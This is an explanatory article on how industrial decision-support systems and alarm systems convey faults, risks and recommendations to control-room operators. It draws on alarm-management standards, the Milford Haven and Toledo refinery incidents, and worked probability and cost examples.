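# How Industrial Decision-Support Systems Share Findings and Risks with Human Operators

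## What a decision-support system has to tell an operator

Refineries, chemical plants, power stations and factories run mostly under automatic control. An operator supervises the plant or production line and acts on information from its systems. An industrial decision-support system is software that helps the operator when something goes wrong or looks likely to. It detects a fault, estimates what the fault may lead to, or suggests what to do, and leaves the decision to the operator. Engineers were already arguing in the 1980s about what such software should show operators. Much of the newer software uses machine learning to derive its rules from past plant data instead of taking them from an engineer, but the practical difficulty is much the same. A correct conclusion helps the plant only if the operator understands it, believes it to the right extent and acts on it.

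### The control room and its computers

In a typical control room, a few operators sit at screens, often a long way from the equipment. The screens show schematic drawings of tanks, pipes and pumps with live numbers beside them, trend lines, and a list of active alarms. Outside, field operators walk their rounds, read local gauges, and turn valves by hand when control-room operators radio them to do so. Computers called the control system run the plant's routine control from moment to moment and feed the operators' screens. If the level in a tank drifts below its target, a controller automatically opens the inlet valve a little further. Interlocks add protection by blocking a step, such as starting a batch, while some condition is unsafe.

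The operator mostly watches and steps in now and then. Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987) pointed out in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems* that people who do little or no manual control cannot rely on a hands-on feel for the process and have to get the information they need from the display.

Engineers usually describe a plant's computers in layers, using the Purdue Model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies, uses this model to show where AI fits. Operational technology means computers that control physical equipment. Sensors and actuators sit at level 0 and local controllers at level 1. Level 2 holds the supervisory systems for a single process or line, including the operator's screens. Level 3 covers the whole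 site and includes the historian, a database of past sensor readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the office networks.

Decision support can run at several of these levels. At level 2, a model can watch live data for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator. At level 3, another can use historian data to predict when a machine will need maintenance. CISA says large language models, the technology behind chatbots, typically run at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data copied out of the plant network. A message about a pump may therefore come from a different computer than the one that draws the pump on the operator's screen, and the two computers may not share the same data.

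### One failing pump

In a hypothetical chemical plant, a pump supplies cooling water to a reactor, and a second, identical pump is on standby. A bearing in the running pump is wearing out. Over three weeks, its vibration doubles and its temperature rises by nine degrees, but neither reading has reached its alarm limit.

The historian stores all of those readings, so a program can compare today's vibration with the vibration at the same speed and load last spring. No operator could do that from memory while supervising several hundred other measurements. But the operator may remember that a fitter moved the vibration sensor on Tuesday. No sensor records that move, and it would explain a jump in the readings.

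The decision-support system uses the trend to produce a finding, which is a conclusion about the plant, in this case that the bearing is wearing. The software contains the pattern behind that conclusion and perhaps a score for how well the data fit, but the operator usually sees neither and doesn't know how many other faults would produce the same pattern. The operator can, however, send somebody to listen to the pump. CISA advises plants to train staff to make this kind of check, validating AI output against other evidence, including their own senses. In the same guidance, CISA warns that models lose accuracy when production changes in ways that their training data did not cover. An operator who knows that the plant switched to a thicker product last week, which the model does not take into account, therefore has a reason to doubt the finding.

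The system must also tell the operator the risk, meaning how likely the finding is to lead to harm, how bad the harm would be, and how soon it could happen. Suppose the program extrapolates the trend and puts failure five to twelve days away. If the second pump is ready, the plant faces a routine repair, but if that pump is in pieces in the workshop, the plant faces the loss of reactor cooling. The program can take the second pump's condition into account only if it has a link to current maintenance records. Rasmussen and Goodstein made access to the actual state of the equipment a basic condition for any computer help with planning.

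The system then recommends an action in response to the finding, such as switching to the standby pump within two days. Software can compare a dozen such options quickly, but the operator may know that the switch should wait until evening because the batch now in the reactor cannot tolerate even a short dip in cooling. The recommendation also assumes that the standby pump works, which the operator may not know unless the screen shows it.

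Cochran, in *Managing Abnormal Situations in the Process Industries I*, a paper from the control-system maker Honeywell, starts from a common model in which a person orients, evaluates and acts. He objects that designers measure this person against the real state of the plant, when people act on what they believe that state to be. In one of his examples, an operator at a chemical plant disbelieved a level reading that had tripped the interlocks. He overrode them, and the reactor exploded. In a hypothetical example, written policy requires a shutdown after a severe upset, but on the last four occasions colleagues who kept the unit running were rewarded and those who followed the policy were ostracized. An operator there would receive a recommendation to shut down with that history in mind, and the software has no record of it.

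An operator can make a mistake when carrying out a good decision. Cochran also lists a case in which an operator was sent to open a valve on one of four identical units, opened it on the wrong unit, and caused a catastrophic fire. The control system records its own commands, but it may have no sensor on a hand valve, in which case the software has to rely on a person to report that the valve was opened.

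Feedback arrives at very different speeds. After the switch, water flow and reactor temperature respond within seconds or minutes, and the operator can see whether cooling has held. The finding about the bearing takes longer to confirm, because somebody has to open the pump, look, and tell whoever maintains the software. CISA describes a fictional project of this type, a model meant to flag generator failures 30 days ahead, and names premature replacement of equipment as its main risk. When a plant replaces a part because of a warning, the failure that would have proved the warning right never happens, and unless someone inspects the old part, neither the operator nor the developer finds out whether it was worn.

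### Situation awareness and workload

The operator needs what researchers call situation awareness, which is knowing the plant's present state, what it means and where it is heading. The standard account is Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), and IEEE's *Situational Awareness* gives its three levels as perception, comprehension and projection. For the pump, perception means noticing that vibration has risen, comprehension means understanding that a bearing is wearing while the standby is out of service, and projection means foreseeing a loss of cooling next week. Endsley treats attention and working memory as critical limits on situation awareness, since a person can take in and hold only so much at once.

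The three levels of situation awareness correspond fairly well to the reading, the finding and the risk, but displaying all three does not guarantee that the operator has situation awareness. An operator who sees only "failure in nine days" has a projection without the reading or finding behind it, and cannot tell when it stops being true.

Operators also work in teams, and Cochran argues that team members need a shared understanding of how the process works, what state it is in, what state they want, and how they plan to get there. On the Piper Alpha oil platform, an operator began to start up equipment before the maintenance crew had finished reconnecting the pipes. Escaping vapour exploded, and 167 people died. According to Cochran, an incident is likely when the operator believes a machine is ready and the fitter believes it is still out of service, whichever of them is right.

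Workload is the mental and physical demand of a task. Experimenters often measure it with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate a task for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Decision support can reduce workload by combining forty readings into one finding, but it can also add to it by raising false alarms. CISA warns that such errors distract operators and can lead to further human error. The extra burden is greatest in an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than anyone can deal with them.

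A low workload does not always come with good situation awareness. An operator who accepts each recommendation without checking it has little work to do, but may end the shift knowing very little about the state of the plant.

### Four stages at which a machine can help

Designers can describe this choice using *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can take over any stage to any degree. In the pump case, automation is high in the first two stages, since sensors and software collect the data and draw the conclusion. It is moderate in the third, where the system proposes an action and the operator chooses. In the fourth, the operator gives the command.

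The model helps a designer decide how far to automate each stage. The main criteria are the effects on the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency, and skills that go unused. The secondary criteria are the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. Under this model, two products labelled "decision support" can differ greatly. One may only gather and sort data, while another recommends a single action and provides a button to accept it.

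The scheme is less reliable for predicting how operators will behave. In their reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models of this family may not describe what operators of complex systems do, and that their predictions can differ frustratingly from what happens in real life. Both sides wanted research to move from constrained, artificial situations towards the problems that designers of real workplaces face. Designers can use the four stages to describe where a machine intervenes, but not to decide whether it should.

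### The Risø argument of 1985

Fifteen years before that model, Rasmussen and Goodstein of Risø, the Danish national laboratory, had asked what the machine should hand over. They first presented their paper at a conference in Italy in September 1985, when designers were still working out what to learn from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. They argued against one response to the accident, which was to analyse more kinds of emergency in advance and store the right answers as procedures, decision tables and automatic sequences.

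It starts from the claim that three parties control a plant: the designer, the computer and the operator. The designer is absent, but the designer's decisions are built into the automatic system and the operator's training. Since no designer can foresee every disturbance, someone on site must be able to finish the design for the situation at hand. On this view, that is the operator's real job, and the operator needs much of the designer's knowledge to do it.

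Rasmussen and Goodstein's paper combines two diagrams to work out what a decision-support system has to tell an operator. The first is now called the decision ladder. A person climbs one side by observing, identifying the state of the plant, interpreting what it implies and ranking goals, then climbs down the other side by planning and acting. Experienced operators skip rungs by recognising a pattern and going straight to the usual response. This is fast and mostly right, but it is dangerous when a rare fault resembles a common one. Rasmussen and Goodstein wanted displays that make operators aware of the danger of a hasty response and then support them through the slower route.

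The second diagram arranges knowledge about the plant by level, from physical equipment at the bottom to purposes at the top. For any item, the level above shows why it is there and the level below shows how it works. The pump, for example, exists to circulate water, which carries away heat, which keeps the reactor safe and productive. In an emergency, the operator should start at the top and first decide whether the whole plant should go to a safer state, then whether other equipment can take over the lost function, and only then look for the root cause. A message about a worn bearing belongs to the bottom level, so somebody has to work out what it means for the plant's functions and purposes.

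Operators get plenty of information from manuals about how equipment works. According to the paper, they rarely get the reasons for its design, which are often in the minutes of old project meetings or known to an engineer who has since changed jobs. This matters most when an operator is deciding whether to override an interlock and needs to know what it was meant to prevent.

The paper then argues against preplanning. A designer may write instructions for typical events and leave the diagnosis to the operator. But real events vary more than the designer's categories, and the available equipment depends on maintenance and on earlier repair errors. Following the instructions exactly will sometimes be wrong, and an operator can't adapt them without knowing the assumptions behind them. Stored diagnoses are no better, because they risk giving "trivial answers in frequent situations and wrong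 answers in rare events", and operators lose confidence in them.

Rasmussen and Goodstein proposed giving operators the designer's conceptual models and the computing power to apply them to live data. If the cooling pump failed, a preplanned system would match the event to the category "pump failure" and display "start standby pump", which is useless if the standby is in the workshop. A Risø-style system would check the sensors against each other, calculate the heat balance around the reactor, and show how much cooling the plant has and how much it needs. It would also list the equipment that could supply the difference and the state of each item. The computer would present these results as neutral statements about the plant, and the operator would set the priorities.

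This is an early statement of what designers would now call an interface problem, because it places the difficulty in the communication between computer and person, however good the diagnosis. The paper also points out that the form of a message matters. The same content can be presented as a neutral fact, advice, an instruction or an order, and each form implies something different about who has authority and who takes the blame.

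The argument is persuasive, but the paper reports no experiment. Goodstein's *Studies of Operator Computer Cooperation on a Small-Scale Nuclear Power Plant Simulator* describes the test bed on which Risø was trying out such displays, a modest model of a pressurised-water reactor, and gives preliminary results. The first paper acknowledges that, under its proposal, the operator does less work combining data but has to find the right display or ask the right question. It also accepts that some events are too fast or too serious to leave to people, and that real systems would have to mix all the approaches.

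Their word "neutral" is probably too strong, since a designer who chooses which balance to calculate and which deviation to highlight is already steering the operator's attention. Machine learning adds a problem they did not have to face. An operator can work through a heat balance with a calculator but can't do the same for a neural network's fault score of 0.87, and there may be no designer's model behind the score to share with the operator. CISA lists this lack of explainability among the risks of AI in plants because it makes errors hard to diagnose and correct.

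Rasmussen and Goodstein expected any system that mixes measured facts, rules of thumb and advice based on somebody else's foresight to lose credibility. Most current products mix them. Even after the software has correctly diagnosed the worn bearing, several questions remain. Does the operator understand the finding well enough to check it? Does "five to twelve days" convey the risk, or only a number? Does the operator's trust in the advice match how often the system is right about pumps like this one? If years of good advice have left the operator out of practice, does the operator or the machine act?

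## Alarms: how a system reports that something is wrong

Most findings still reach the operator as alarms. An alarm combines a sound, a flashing mark on the screen and a short message. In the simplest case, it means that one measurement has crossed a limit. The worn bearing in the cooling-water pump had not yet set off an alarm.

*Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), published by the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, describes an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. A message that a pump has started on schedule requires no action, so it is not an alarm and belongs in a log.

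### How engineers build an alarm

For the pump, an engineer first chooses the variable, bearing vibration, and then a limit, say 7 millimetres per second. The limit has to leave the operator enough time to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem and respond before damage occurs. If vibration usually takes two hours to climb from 7 to a damaging level, and changing pumps takes twenty minutes, the limit leaves plenty of time. A tank alarm that sounds four minutes before the tank overflows is close to useless if somebody has to walk to the valve. Lowering a limit gives the operator more time, but normal fluctuations will then set off the alarm more often.

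Vibration readings fluctuate. If the alarm limit is 7 and the reading hovers between 6.9 and 7.1, every upward crossing triggers a new alarm, and engineers call the result a chattering alarm. They can add a deadband, which keeps the alarm active until the reading has fallen clearly below the limit, say to 6.5. They can also add a delay, so that the alarm sounds only after the reading has stayed above 7 for ten seconds. The delay always leaves the operator ten seconds less to respond, even when the bearing is about to seize.

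Each alarm also has a priority and a message. The priority usually depends on how serious the consequence is and how soon the operator must act, and the control system shows it by colour or tone. The message might read "P-101A vibration high". This identifies a reading that has passed its limit, but the operator still has to diagnose the cause.

When the alarm comes in, the operator presses a button to acknowledge it, which silences the sound and turns the flashing light steady. The light goes out only when the vibration returns to normal. An acknowledgement proves only that somebody pressed the button, not that they understood the message or acted on it.

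### How one fault sets off many alarms

Suppose the bearing seizes and the pump stops. Within a few minutes the control system may report a tripped motor, low discharge pressure, low cooling-water flow, high reactor temperature, very high reactor temperature and high reactor pressure. If the interlocks then shut the reactor down, every pump and heater that stops with it can raise its own alarm for low flow or low temperature, even though a stopped unit isn't supposed to have flow. All of these messages are correct, but there are so many because engineers design each alarm separately and assume that everything else in the plant is working.

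An alarm list shows alarms in order of arrival, which may differ from the order of cause. If a motor trip causes low pressure, but the motor-trip alarm has a five-second delay and the pressure alarm has none, the pressure alarm appears first. The IChemE Safety Centre identifies a related problem in plants that lack a clear alarm policy, where causes and effects appear at similar priority.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

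Plants take their benchmarks mainly from three documents. EEMUA, an association of companies that own and operate industrial plant, publishes the guide EEMUA 191, now in its fourth edition (EEMUA, 2024). The International Society of Automation (ISA) publishes the American standard, ISA-18.2. The international standard is IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (IEC, 2022).

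An alarm flood, by the usual definition, begins when one operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The IChemE Safety Centre compiled the other common targets in 2021, from the editions then in force:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per 10 minutes in steady running | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
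| Share of time in flood | under 1% | over 2.5% |
| Stale alarms (active for about 24 hours or more) | under 5 | over 20 |
| Share of all alarms from the ten most frequent | under 1% | over 5% |
| Split of priorities | about 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | no figure |

EEMUA's peak figure is 20 alarms in ten minutes, twice that of IEC and ISA. On the blog ISA Interchange, ISA calls fewer than six alarms an hour very likely acceptable, about twelve the most an operator can manage, and more than thirty very likely too many, but adds that not everyone accepts these numbers. The IChemE Safety Centre advises small plants to adjust the targets, but many plants copy them directly, according to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering.

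The average is based on an operator needing about ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the reading start to recover. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, take the same allowance from EEMUA 191, at six high-priority alarms an hour. If ten minutes is right, an operator at the flood threshold of ten alarms in ten minutes is receiving ten times as many as anyone could work through properly. According to Chemical Engineering, that rate is acceptable only for short periods, and only if the alarms are simple. The threshold therefore marks roughly where operators start to miss things, not a rate they can work at comfortably.

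Plants have had these benchmarks for years and often fail to meet them. Johnsen and Park report that when Norway's petroleum regulator audited alarm systems in 2021 and 2022, only one installation received no remarks.

### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Lightning started a fire that forced the crude distillation unit to shut down. This unit fed the Pembroke Cracking Company's units. Staff also shut those down that morning, except for the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products.

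In the cracker, a valve at the outlet of one vessel was shut while the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept filling the vessel until liquid escaped through the pressure-relief system into the flare line, which could not handle it. A pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons. The cloud reached a source of ignition about 110 metres away and exploded, about five hours after the trouble began. The fires burned until Tuesday evening.

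*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary of the accident by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists an excessive number of alarms among several failures because it made the operators' response less effective. The screens also gave no proper overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms might have given the operators time to notice that liquid kept entering the vessel and none was leaving, although the false valve indication would have remained. Noticing this requires comparing two flows, which an alarm with a single limit cannot do.

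### Toledo, 2022

*Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), gives a much fuller count of alarms at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio. On the morning of 20 September 2022, a leak there led to the emergency shutdown of one unit and upset others. One operator normally ran the console for crude distillation and several neighbouring units. That console received 3,712 alarms between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m., about five a minute. For four of those hours, the rate was above 50 in ten minutes. EEMUA's scale for the period after an upset rates 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes as hard to cope with. Above 100, the operator is very likely to stop using the alarm system altogether.

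At 5:41 p.m. a refinery's board operator, the person at the console, opened a valve that sent naphtha, a light flammable liquid, to a tower that was handling only vapour. The tower began to fill. A board operator shelved its two high-level alarms, which temporarily removed them from the active list. Naphtha then overflowed through a bypass line into a drum that normally holds fuel gas for the furnaces.

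The drum's high-level alarm appeared at 6:10 p.m. in the colour reserved for high priority. From then until 6:17, the console received 55 alarms, about one every nine seconds. A board operator did not radio the field operators until 6:17, just after a second alarm for a higher level. Two of the field operators, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, opened the drum to drain it and released naphtha to the ground. The vapour ignited at 6:46 and both men died. The day's events caused about $597 million in damage.

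Between 5:30 and 6:45, the most frequent alarm on the board operators' screens was for high flow from the coker gas plant to the drum, the path the naphtha was taking. At 6:30 it went off 22 times in one minute. CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it, and the valve stayed open until 7:04.

CSB concludes that the alarm flood contributed to the deaths by delaying and confusing the response. The seven-minute gap and one operator's memory of feeling "very overwhelmed" fit that account. But CSB lists the flood as one of five contributing factors, and it is hard to say how much difference fewer alarms would have made. Naphtha had filled the same drum by the same route in 2019, and the refinery had not effectively told its board operators about it. The refinery also had no procedure for a high liquid level in the drum. Even with fewer alarms, an operator would still have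 needed to know that the bypass could carry liquid.

The refinery's monthly figures showed little sign of the alarm flood that came on the day of the fire. In January 2022 the console averaged 4.85 alarms an hour, and only 0.18% of ten-minute periods contained more than ten. On the day of the fire it averaged 254.5 an hour. The ISA-18.2 target limits time in flood to 1%, measured over at least 30 days. That allows 7.2 hours in a 30-day month, so a plant can meet the target even if one operator spends most of a shift in a flood. CSB asked ISA to add targets for individual floods, such as their length and peak rate.

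CSB also asked the refinery's new owner to stop relying on a monthly average. According to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* of December 2024, the owner now analyses alarm floods daily, reviews each ten-minute period in which alarms exceed a set number, and has significantly improved the console's performance. CSB closed the recommendation on that basis, but the summary contains no alarm rates from before and after the changes.

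### Why a good detector can produce mostly false alarms

Many of the Toledo alarms were true but useless because they repeated what the operators already knew. At a plant where faults are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false.

When faults are rare, even a detector that catches most of them can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a fault is present in 1 hour in 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of faults and alarms falsely in 2% of normal hours. In 100,000 hours, there are 100 faulty hours and 99,900 normal ones. The detector alarms in 95 of the faulty hours and 1,998 of the normal ones, so about 4.5% of its 2,093 alarms are true.

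In general, if *p* is the share of hours with a fault, *d* the share of faults caught and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are true = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The false alarms swamp the true ones because normal hours are so much more common. The formula also shows which improvements are worth paying for:

| Hours with a fault | Faults caught | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are true |
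|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 2% | 4.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 2% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 70% | 0.1% | 41% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 2% | 32% |

Catching every fault barely raises the share of alarms that are true. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% raises that share to about 49%, but if the engineer does this simply by raising the limit, the detector will also miss more faults, as in the fourth row, where it misses 30 in 100. The last row shows the same detector on a machine that is ten times as likely to be faulty, perhaps an old pump just after a restart. An alarm there is about seven times as likely to be true, although the message on the screen is identical.

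A supplier who quotes only "95% detection, 2% false alarms" has therefore not told the plant what share of the alarms will be real. The supplier may not know, because that share depends on how often the plant's pumps fail. Two hundred such detectors on one console would also raise about four false alarms an hour, which is most of the six alarms an hour that ISA considers acceptable.

### Compliance and reliance

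The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance from reliance in *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings* (2004). Compliance means acting when the system warns, and reliance means calmly getting on with other work when it is silent. False alarms weaken compliance, while missed faults weaken reliance.

False alarms mainly reduce compliance. After twenty false alarms on a pump, an operator responds more slowly to the next one or ignores it. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that when a plant has too many alarms in steady running, operators stop believing them and get into the habit of ignoring them. Missed faults mainly reduce reliance. An operator who has found a wrecked bearing that the detector missed goes back to checking the vibration trend by hand, which takes time from other work on the console.

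Operators get very unequal practice at the two habits. With the detector in the example, an operator would see more than 2,000 alarms in eleven years and learn quickly that most are false. The detector would miss only five faults in the same period, about one in every 20,000 silent hours, so daily experience would teach the operator almost nothing about when silence is wrong. The habits may also affect each other, since an operator who concludes from the false alarms that a detector is badly made could reasonably doubt its silence too.

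It is usually still a mistake to ignore a detector that is right only 4.5% of the time, or about once in 22 alarms. If each check takes ten minutes, finding one real fault takes under four hours on average, which is worthwhile if a seized pump would stop the plant for two days. An alarm of this quality justifies a look at the pump but not a shutdown. The calculation changes in an alarm flood, when the operator doesn't have ten minutes for each alarm.

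### Alarms that state how likely the fault is

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, so a borderline reading and a certain failure look the same. A likelihood alarm has several grades, such as "possible fault" and "probable fault", so the operator can match the response to the strength of the evidence.

*Likelihood Alarm Displays* (Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, 1988) tested alarms that report how likely a signal is. Participants performed a main tracking task while also watching a display of four numbers and deciding whether the numbers came from a signal or from noise. A simulated monitoring system indicated the likelihood of a signal, using colour in one version and synthetic speech in the other. Automated monitoring could improve performance on both tasks. Participants used the stated likelihood in their decisions, and the graded likelihood information did not necessarily add to the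 demands on their attention.

*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared graded alarms with on-off alarms while participants also did a second task. Only some participants could check alarms against the raw data. With graded alarms, people trusted the system more, complied with alarms more often and did better at both tasks. Being able to check improved their decisions about alarms under either system. Checking worsened their performance on the second task only when the alarms were on-off. Participants did best with graded alarms that they could check.

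People used the grades fairly well in these experiments, but they saw many faults in one session. A plant is a harder test because its faults are so rare. Suppose the detector in the example sorts its 2,093 alarms into two grades. "Probable" contains 60 true alarms and 60 false ones, and "possible" contains the other 35 true alarms and 1,938 false ones. "Probable" alarms are right half the time, which is a great improvement. "Possible" alarms are right less than 2% of the time, so an operator will probably learn to ignore them, even though they include more than a third of the faults that the detector caught.

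The likelihood of a problem is also different from its priority. A possible toxic leak may need an immediate check even if it is unlikely, while a filter that is certainly blocked may be able to wait until Monday. If one colour shows both likelihood and priority, the operator cannot tell which has changed when the colour changes.

### What each remedy can hide

Engineers usually begin by going through the list of alarms and deleting those that have no defined action for the operator to take. Under ISA-18.2, an alarm could move to another system if the operator can respond only by telling someone else. A full review takes a lot of work, so the IChemE Safety Centre allows plants with acceptable figures to fix only the "bad actors", the few alarms that repeat most.

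Reducing repeat alarms would not have ended the alarm flood at Toledo. Between 5:30 and 6:45 p.m. the console received 765 alarms from 203 sources, about 102 every ten minutes, and the six busiest sources produced 47.2% of them. If engineers had silenced those six completely, about 54 alarms would have remained in every ten minutes. Even if deadbands and delays had held each of the 203 sources to a single alarm, the rate would have been 27 every ten minutes, still well over the flood threshold. Fewer repeats would probably have let the operators concentrate on the upset, as CSB argues. But one of the six sources was the high-flow alarm that pointed to the open valve, so a plant that simply deletes its noisiest alarms may lose its best evidence of what is wrong.

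Prioritising marks the urgent alarms but doesn't remove any of the others. The drum's level alarm had the right priority, and the operator still took seven minutes to call. At 100 alarms in ten minutes, even if only the ideal 5% are high priority, the operator faces five urgent problems at once, each needing perhaps ten minutes. Engineers also set most priorities in advance for a typical situation, so a routine alarm keeps its low priority even when it is the first sign of something serious. The section on recommended actions describes a simulator experiment with prioritised alarms.

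Shelving lets an operator silence an alarm temporarily, which is useful when the operator already knows a sensor is faulty. At Toledo, operators could shelve some alarms for up to twelve hours and others only briefly or not at all. During an alarm flood, it is tempting to shelve any alarm that keeps coming back, but the tower's level alarms kept coming back because the tower was filling.

Automatic suppression hides alarms that make no sense in the plant's current state, such as a low-flow alarm for a pump that is off. This can reduce alarm floods, but only if the software identifies that state correctly. At Milford Haven, the control system showed a shut valve as open, and suppression logic that used that signal could have hidden the wrong alarms. At Toledo, the tower was supposed to contain only vapour until someone opened a valve. The refinery already used some alarms that changed with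 the plant's state, but the flood still happened. IEC 62682 has separate clauses on displays for shelved alarms and for alarms suppressed by design, so that operators can see which alarms are missing from their list.

Grouping by root cause comes closest to giving the operator a finding. The software traces forty alarms to one event and shows a single line, "cooling-water pump tripped", with the forty beneath it. Some products also predict alarms before they sound, and the section on products now on sale covers them. Grouping can hide a second fault that begins during the first. If a cooling-water pipe starts to leak just after the pump trips, the software may put the leak's low-flow alarm under the pump trip, which already explains low flow. Rasmussen and Goodstein's objection to stored diagnoses applies here, since the grouping is most likely to be wrong in a rare event that nobody foresaw.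 Operators at Toledo faced a leak in the morning, a change of crude oil in the afternoon and an open valve at 5:41 p.m., and a system that attributed everything to the morning leak would have hidden the valve problem. The operator needs to be able to open the group, see when each alarm arrived, and find any that the named cause does not explain.

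## Risk estimates: how likely, how bad and how soon

Suppose the operator opens the group of alarms and agrees with the software's finding that the cooling-water pump has tripped. The risk also depends on whether the standby pump is ready.

A risk message needs to give the probability, the consequence, the time left to act, and how uncertain all three are. For the worn bearing, it might read: "The bearing has a one in three chance of seizing within 12 days. Reactor cooling would stop, because pump B is out of service until Thursday. This estimate is based on 14 similar bearings." *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025) uses a similar definition from the risk researcher Terje Aven, which defines risk as specified consequences, a measure of their uncertainty, and the knowledge behind them. Designers can easily leave that knowledge off a screen.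 An estimate from 14 bearings may be the same as one from 1,400, but the operator has much more reason to have the first one checked.

### How software arrives at the estimate

If the fault may already be present, the probability is the share of similar alarms that turn out to be true, which was 4.5% for the detector in the alarms section. If an accident takes several failures in a row, the program multiplies their probabilities. For example, if a pipe has a 1 in 100 chance of leaking in a given year, and the valve that should isolate the leak fails to close 2% of the time, the yearly chance of a leak that nobody can isolate is 1 in 5,000. If the valve is stuck open, that chance rises fiftyfold to 1 in 100. The calculation assumes that the valve's 2% failure rate stays the same when the pipe is leaking. A hard frost can crack the pipe and freeze the valve on the same night, in which case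 the program's figure is far too low.

Estimates of consequences usually come from an analysis that engineers made in advance. That analysis goes out of date when the plant changes, for example when somebody takes the standby pump apart.

Many programs predict a machine's remaining useful life, which is how long it can still do its job. The simplest method is to extend a trend. If the bearing's vibration is 3 millimetres per second below the level at which such bearings seize, the bearing has five days left if vibration rises by 0.6 a day, and twelve if it rises by 0.25. The future rate cannot be known in advance, partly because it depends on how hard the plant runs the pump next week. *Survey of prognostics methods for condition-based maintenance in engineering systems* (2019) therefore treats a prediction as two outputs, a time to failure and a confidence limit, and advises businesses to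 base decisions on the limits instead of the single value.

*Accurate Remaining Useful Life Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) warns that noisy sensors can make the predicted range too wide to be useful for planning. A range from one model also doesn't account for how other reasonable models' predictions might differ. *Rashomon perspective for measuring uncertainty in the survival predictive maintenance models* (2025) compared 19 models on CMAPSS, a standard set of simulated jet-engine failures, and concluded that relying on a single model may be riskier for some subsets of the data. Uncertainty also grew for predictions further ahead, where fewer engines were left to learn from.

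### When a warning justifies action

The simplest decision rule compares the expected loss with the cost of doing something about it. If *p* is the probability of harm, *L* the loss and *C* the cost of intervening, the operator should intervene when

*p* × *L* > *C*

or, put another way, when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. The rule assumes that the intervention prevents the loss.

Suppose a seized pump would cost the plant $1 million, and switching to the standby and replacing the bearing early would cost $20,000. Intervening is then worthwhile if the chance of a seizure is above 2%. A warning that is 4.5% likely to be true represents an expected loss of $45,000, so the operator should act on it even though it is probably false. If the only way to intervene is a shutdown that costs $60,000, the threshold rises to 6% and the same warning no longer justifies intervening.

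Operators usually have a third option, which is to check. Suppose a field operator can find out for certain whether the bearing is worn, at a cost of $500, before the pump fails:

| What the operator does | Expected cost if intervening costs $20,000 | Expected cost if intervening costs $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| Intervenes at once | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Checks, and intervenes only if the fault is real | $1,400 | $3,200 |

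Checking is by far the cheapest choice in both columns, but only if there is time for it. If the pump might seize before the field operator arrives, the choice is between the first two rows.

The intervention may also fail. If a standby pump that has sat idle for a year has only a 40% chance of starting, switching to it avoids 40% of the expected loss, or $18,000, which is less than the $20,000 the switch costs. The section on recommended actions describes a cost model for a formaldehyde plant. For risks to life, a company may set a limit on the risk instead of putting a price on it. DNV's *Quantitative tool for managing safety barriers during operations* describes software that predicts how long a plant can keep running with weakened protection before the risk becomes intolerable.

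An operator who sees only "alarm" cannot apply any of these rules. The same message can come from an ordinary pump, where it is 4.5% likely to be true, or from an old pump just after a restart, where it is 32% likely. If the only remedy is a $60,000 shutdown, the operator should leave the first pump running and stop the second. The message also omits the size of the loss and whether there is time to send somebody.

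People can learn some of this from experience. In 2010, Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, gave 56 participants a simulated chemical-plant task in which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true, depending on the group. After 100 practice trials with feedback on their errors, participants estimated these shares fairly well, but guessed too high at 10% and too low at 70% and 90%. Their responses fit the decision rule less well. Under that rule, an operator who can't tell the alarms apart should answer all of them or none. Participants answered nearly every alarm at 70% and 90%, but at lower shares they answered roughly the proportion they believed to be true. An operator who answered 4.5% of the pump alarms because 4.5% were true would miss nearly every worn bearing.

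### Whether the probabilities are right

A system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, events it gives a 10% chance should happen about 10% of the time. The neural network's fault score of 0.87 mentioned earlier can't be read as a probability until developers have compared past scores with real faults. They can sort those scores into bands, work out what share of each band were real faults, and rescale the scores to match those shares.

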